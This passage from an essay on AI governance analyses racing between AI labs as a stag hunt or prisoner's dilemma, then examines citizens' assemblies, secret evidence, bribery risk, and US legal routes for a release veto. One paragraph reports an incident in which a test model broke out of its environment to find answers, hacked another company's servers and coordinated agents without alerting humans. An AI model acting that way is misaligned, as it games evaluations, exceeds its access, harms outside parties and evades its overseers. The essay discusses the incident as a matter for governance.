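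The argument fails if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from pacing for every possible value of *p*. Even if a perfectly honest witness made a laboratory certain that its rival would pace, the laboratory would get 5 by racing and only 4 by pacing. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a shared slowdown to a shared race.

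| Value of racing while the rival paces | How sure a laboratory must be that its rival will pace |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
| 3.5 | 80% |
| 4 | 100% |
| 5 | No level of confidence is enough |

Which game the companies are playing depends partly on how dangerous they think racing for a lead is. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 5 if all goes well, but racing adds a probability *r* of a disaster that the slowdown would avoid. If a company counts disaster as 0, no worse than falling behind, racing alone is worth 5(1 − *r*), and the company prefers it until *r* reaches 20 percent. If it counts disaster as −10, racing alone is worth 5 − 15*r*, and the company prefers the slowdown once *r* passes about 7 percent. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the odds of AI killing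 everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. If racing added a risk of 10 percent, the first company would still race, while the second would prefer a shared slowdown.

Landemore and Tang describe a lead in AI as temporary and liable to ruin everyone, including the leader. Governments may disagree. Hendrix reports that President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins." If he means this, he ranks racing alone above every other outcome. Trump also said that the country could have guardrails, so the remark doesn't settle his preferences, but it is a bad sign for a plan that needs Washington to prefer cooperation.

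Tang's own essay, published eight days before the joint one, is in tension with it. Tang wrote that under voluntary promises, whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, and that shared rules are needed to break the deadlock. Tang's example was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In Tang's account, manufacturers changed refrigerants only after the treaty set an end date and investors forced them to.

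Rules can turn a prisoner's dilemma back into a stag hunt. Suppose racing alone is worth 5, but any laboratory that races incurs a penalty of 1.5. Racing is then worth 3.5 alone and 0.5 against a racing rival, and a laboratory should pace if it thinks its rival is at least 50 percent likely to pace. If inspectors catch only half of violations, the penalty must be 3 to have the same effect. Landemore's August essay suggests some penalties, including exclusion from joint safety research and from preferential deals on chips and computing power. These might deter a small country that has to import its chips. They would have less effect on the United States unless the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment joined in.

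A witness must also be accurate. If a laboratory thinks there is an even chance that its rival is pacing, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time reports that the rival is pacing, the probability rises to 80 percent and the laboratory should pace too. If the witness is right only 60 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 60 percent and the laboratory should race. A laboratory that starts at 30 percent needs a witness who is right at least 82 percent of the time before it should pace. Citizens can't detect a hidden training run, so an assembly could be no more accurate than its inspectors. It could be more independent, since a hundred people from many countries are harder to accuse of working for OpenAI or Beijing than an evaluator OpenAI has hired. But an international inspection agency might be just as independent and have more expertise.

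### Values for citizens, diagnosis for engineers

The blog post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (August 2026) divides the work between citizens and experts. It separates four tasks:

- **Setting values and limits.** Citizens should deliberate about what society wants from AI and how much risk it will bear. The work is slow, but it can happen before any particular incident.
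- **Diagnosing a technical incident.** Specialists should do this, because it needs speed and knowledge that assemblies lack, and because sharing the details could itself be dangerous.
- **Running an emergency response.** Officials should act, within bounds that an assembly has helped to set beforehand.
- **Reviewing conduct.** Citizens should judge afterward whether companies and officials kept to accepted norms.

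Tang describes an incident that illustrates the division. In 2026 a model that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment to find the answers and hacked into another AI company's servers. Hundreds of agents worked together, and none tried to alert a human. OpenAI's later report admitted that such cheating had happened before. An assembly could not have helped that day, when someone had to find the agents and shut them down. It could have decided a year earlier whether a company may keep testing agents that have already cheated. It could also have asked afterward why the earlier cheating became public only after an outside company was harmed.

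This division fits the evidence from Snohomish County and Switzerland, where members were better at saying who should be responsible for a system's mistakes than at setting error rates. But deciding whether to release a model requires both estimating how much it would help an amateur make a pathogen and judging whether that much help is tolerable. If engineers make the estimate alone, they can get the model released by reporting a risk just below the citizens' limit. An assembly that sets limits therefore needs a second group of experts to check the engineers' estimate, preferably a group the developer did not choose.

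Citizens would also have to specify what to slow down. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compares AI tools to transport ranging from bicycles to rockets. Tang thinks safe and useful tools such as translation should keep accelerating, while computing power meant for systems beyond our understanding should go to areas known to be safe. This mandate is attractive because members would choose between uses instead of voting for or against AI. However, the same general-purpose model may both translate menus and search for software vulnerabilities, so members would often have to restrict particular abilities or users.

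### Evidence that members cannot publish

A company may have good reasons to keep safety evidence secret, since test results can contain instructions for an attack, details of an unrepaired vulnerability or trade secrets. Members who cannot see this material have to trust the company's summary, and if they can see it but not discuss it in public, everyone else has to trust them. Tang wants every check on AI to be "thoroughly open and transparent," but some of the most important evidence cannot be made public.

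Courts protect sensitive evidence with closed hearings and penalties for leaks, and an assembly could do the same. It should avoid full security clearances, because a government that decides which members may hear the evidence can also remove those it finds inconvenient. Members often would not need the dangerous details. For example, inspectors could tell them that amateurs using the model completed three times as many steps toward making a toxin as those without it, without naming the toxin or the steps. Experts chosen by the company's critics could see the full results and tell members whether the summary was fair.

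This depends on inspectors whose jobs don't depend on the developer. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) says that safety claims for AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select, and proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators independently. An assembly could then pick an accredited evaluator without taking the developer's money. Inspectors who must ask the company for every file can report only on what it shows them, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether even Anthropic's offer of access to outsiders will produce meaningful oversight.

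### Whose names go into the lottery

If a global assembly of 100 people were chosen in proportion to population, about 18 seats would go to India, 17 to China and only four to the United States, even when the assembly was judging American companies. This follows from the principle that everyone affected should have a say, but it is hard to imagine Congress giving such a body power over those companies. An ordinary law could give an American assembly that power, but people abroad would have no seats. The two could work together, with a national assembly ruling on releases under its country's law and a global one advising on limits that all countries should adopt.

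Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It’s Too Late* suggests another basis for membership, arguing that the public must have a say in AI because companies build its productive power from the public's information. A Kenyan whose posts helped train a model would then have a claim on its developer, wherever the developer is based. But someone who has never been online would have no such claim, even though she is equally at risk from a pandemic.

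China is the hardest case for a global witness. The organizers could not send invitations there without the government's permission, and Chinese members might not dare to contradict its policy. Leaving China out would be simpler, but Beijing would then have little reason to believe the witness. Beijing could also be suspicious of the plan because Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Holding the assembly under the UN would reassure China, which is a permanent member of the Security Council. But Taiwan is not a UN member, and the organizers would have to decide whether its citizens could enter the lottery.

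Deliberation in China is possible on some subjects. In 2005 the township of Zeguo worked with Fishkin on a deliberative poll in which a random sample of residents ranked local building projects, and the local government used the ranking. But local projects such as sewage plants are much less politically sensitive than a contest with the United States. It might be more realistic for each country to run its own assembly, using the same briefing materials, while inspectors whom both governments accept check the laboratories. American citizens would then have to rely on the inspectors, because a Chinese assembly could not safely accuse its own government of cheating.

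It would help if assemblies in different countries shared a common body of evidence. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which first met in March 2026, could brief many of them. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that such panels must balance scientific independence against political legitimacy, and decline when they lose that balance. An assembly that relied on the panel would inherit this problem.

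### Lobbying ordinary people

Members of an assembly would be tempting targets for bribery. If 52 of 99 members meant to block a release, a company would need to change only three votes for the release to pass 50 to 49. Bribing those three members with $10 million each would be cheap compared with a delay that could cost billions. In an assembly of 1,000 with 525 votes against the release, the company would have to change 26 votes, and at least one of the people it bribed would probably reveal the scheme.

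Organizers could draw members shortly before the first meeting, keep their names secret until the vote, and make bribing them a crime, as it is for jurors. They could also require everyone who contacts a member to do so on the record. Secrecy would, however, prevent outsiders from checking that members are ordinary citizens with no shares in the developer. An auditor could check this privately, and the organizers could publish the names after the vote.

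Bans on private contact would not stop a company from advertising heavily in members' hometowns. Members preparing at home may also ask a chatbot whether the new model is safe, and the company under review may have built that chatbot, which would be a kind of lobbying no earlier assembly had to face. Forbidding members to use chatbots would be impractical, but the organizers could give them several competing models and record the answers so that critics could point out errors at the next session.

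### What happens when members disagree

If the assembly reaches no decision, a company will want its release to go ahead and its critics will want it blocked. Requiring a large majority for either answer makes this default more powerful, even though it looks like a fair compromise. Suppose a body of 99 needs 66 votes to approve a release and 66 to block it. If between 40 and 60 percent of the informed public favor the release, a fairly drawn body will reach neither threshold at least about nine times in ten. The default set in law would then decide nearly every contested case.

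The default when an assembly is divided could depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If a company wants to publish a model's weights, which is irreversible, a divided vote should probably block the release. If the company will run the model on its own computers and can switch it off, a divided vote could allow a limited release, with a second hearing after 90 days. A pause in training could lapse by default if inspectors find that rivals have not stopped, so that a careful laboratory does not pause alone and receive the payoff of 0 in the stag hunt.

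Members could also avoid many deadlocks by voting on conditions. Someone who would reject an unrestricted release might accept one that gives hospitals access but excludes anonymous users. Members would still need a deadline, or a company could wear them down with repeated revised offers.

### A veto that a court would enforce

The simplest legal route in the United States would be a license. Congress could require one for training or releasing models above a certain level of capability, and make the assembly's approval a condition of getting it. The law would also have to make companies give notice and wait, admit inspectors to laboratories and data centers, and face penalties large enough to deter violations. A court order to switch the model off would be a stronger deterrent than a fixed fine of $10 million, which would be a minor expense for a company that expected to earn billions from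 the model.

The Supreme Court has let Congress make a federal rule depend on a private vote. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), it upheld a law that allowed compulsory inspection at a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers who voted approved. Three years earlier, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, it had struck down a law that let a majority of the coal industry fix wages and hours for the rest. Congress wrote the tobacco rule and the growers only decided whether it took effect, while the coal producers and miners could write rules for their competitors. An assembly that voted yes or no under standards set by Congress would therefore be legally safer than one that wrote its own standards. Its members, unlike the coal producers, would also have no business interest in the result.

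Other constitutional problems would remain. The president, a court or the head of a department must normally appoint anyone who holds a continuing federal position with significant authority, and selection by lottery doesn't meet that requirement. This might be less of a problem for a panel drawn for a single case, which looks more like a jury, and Congress could have an appointed official issue the formal order. Developers who wanted to publish model weights might argue that the First Amendment protects the weights as speech. No close precedent exists for giving a randomly selected body this kind of power, so a company with billions at stake would almost certainly sue.

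If an assembly can temporarily suspend a model's release and pass the final decision to Congress, Congress can overrule or extend the suspension only by passing a new law, which the president can veto. A vote of one house has not been enough since *INS v. Chadha* (1983). If the suspension lasted 90 days and Congress could not agree, the company would be free to release the model on the 91st day, unless the original law made the suspension continue.

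The government would also have to detect violations. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that auditors can independently verify. A license could cover every model sold in the United States, including foreign ones, but it could not stop a laboratory abroad from training a model or publishing its weights. Preventing that would require other governments to pass similar laws and let inspectors in, as under the kind of treaty Tang has in mind.
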